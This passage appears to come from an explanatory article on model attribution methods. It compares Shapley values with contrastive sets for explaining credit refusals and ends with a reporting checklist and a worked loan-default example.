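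The two models thus have the same Shapley values, but the applicant needs different advice under each. If the penalty applies only when both factors are present, correcting one is enough to get the loan. If either factor triggers the penalty, the applicant has to correct both, or correct delinquency and inquiries instead. Contrastive sets, the smallest groups of factors whose correction would reverse the decision, distinguish the two cases.

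| How short history and high utilisation add 4 | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|
| only together | {history}, {utilisation}, {delinquency, inquiries} |
| either is enough | {history, utilisation}, {delinquency, inquiries} |

### What each purpose supports

The 2022 circular describes several purposes of the notice, drawing on court decisions and a 1976 Senate report. One is to deter discrimination, since lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The notice should also help people improve their credit and correct mistakes. These purposes come from the act's history, so they still matter even though the bureau has withdrawn the circular.

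If the notice is meant to help applicants correct mistakes, testing one factor at a time suits that purpose, because a mistake is often confined to one entry. The notice should list every factor whose correction alone would reverse the refusal. If there are none, the lender should look for the smallest groups of factors that would reverse it when corrected together, and tell the applicant which factors are in each group.

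A lender that wants to help applicants improve should also use contrastive sets, but with changes an applicant could realistically make. An applicant can pay off debt within months but can't lengthen a credit history at will. Someone with 90% utilisation may be able to cut it to 50%, so the lender should run the model at 50% as well as at the reference value. The lender still can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it.

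Deterring discrimination requires a criterion that doesn't leave out a protected characteristic when it affects the decision. Suppose sex replaced short history in the example, so that being a woman and having high utilisation together added 4. Sex would get a Shapley value of 2 and be left out of a notice that lists two reasons, although changing the recorded sex would reverse the decision. Changing one input at a time would reveal this, but, as with the job applicants earlier, it could miss sex if the model also used a title such as "Ms", so the lender also has to change sex and title together.

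Shapley values suit someone who wants to divide the difference of 9.5 between the applicant and the reference without counting any effect twice. They would be the right basis for a notice if "principal reasons" meant the factors with the largest shares of that difference. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that requires this reading, but they don't claim that single changes should decide the matter either. Contrastive sets seem a better starting point for a notice to the applicant, because two of the notice's purposes depend on what would change the decision. Shapley values could then help choose among factors when there are too many to list.

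Computing time doesn't force a lender to choose between the methods. With ten factors and one reference profile, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values. Running the model on all of them gives the exact Shapley values and every contrastive set for that comparison. Because this requires no sampling, it also addresses part of the 2022 circular's concern about approximate explanations.

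### Finding a fault or learning about the world

A developer looking for a spurious cue, such as the source tag on the horse pictures, needs to know whether the model responds to the cue, regardless of whether the cue predicts the label. Attributions can at most suggest where to look. It is more useful to add the cue to many ordinary pictures, remove it from others, and count how often the decision changes.

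Planting a known cue shows whether an attribution method can find it, but Sarpong and Commey warn that the planted task must match the fault one is looking for. A method that finds a watermark in the corner may miss a model's reliance on overall brightness.

A scientist who wants to learn about the world needs a different criterion. To find which measurements contain information about an outcome, the attribution should measure relevance to the label, and the result should hold across many equally accurate models. If the scientist uses Shapley values, conditional replacement suits this purpose.

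Even then, the result is about prediction, not causes. Sarpong and Commey criticise published claims that a high attribution shows that a feature matters to the underlying phenomenon, or that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. In the loan example, closing the gap in credit history may lower the predicted risk without making the borrower more likely to repay. Testing whether it affects repayment requires an experiment or a causal model with defensible assumptions.

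### What to report

In their survey of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

- the model and the output being explained;
- what counts as a feature, and any grouping or processing before display;
- the baseline or reference distribution;
- how the method represents absent features;
- the path or sampling scheme;
- which axioms the method satisfies;
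- the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds;
- the result of a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights;
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
- known failure modes that may apply.

The example is a short report on a credit-risk model made of decision trees. It specifies the output (the probability of default), the inputs (the data set's 14 columns), the 1,000 reference records and the method (exact Shapley values with interventional replacement). It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. With this information, another researcher could reproduce the scores and see some of their limits.

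But the checklist has no separate item for the claim the attribution is meant to support, which makes the test hard to judge. The example gives an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise. Infidelity treats each score as a rate of change, but a Shapley value generally isn't one, because it measures a contribution relative to a reference. Even a perfect result for small changes wouldn't show which factors were the principal reasons for a refusal.

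A report should therefore state the claim and choose the test to match. For the applicant whose short history and high utilisation count only together, the main entries could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | the version that made the decision, with the inputs in each of the four factors |
| Output | log-odds of default, 1.5 for this applicant; the lender refuses anyone above −2 |
| Claim | correcting either short history or high utilisation alone would reverse the refusal |
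| Replacement rule | the corrected factor takes its value from the approved reference profile, and the others keep the applicant's values |
| Test | run the model with each factor corrected alone |
| Result | −2.5 for history and for utilisation, −1.5 for delinquency, −1 for inquiries; the claim is true |

If either factor alone were enough to trigger the penalty, the same test would give 1.5 for history and 1.5 for utilisation, and the claim would be false. The lender would then have to claim that correcting both would reverse the refusal, and test the two corrections together.
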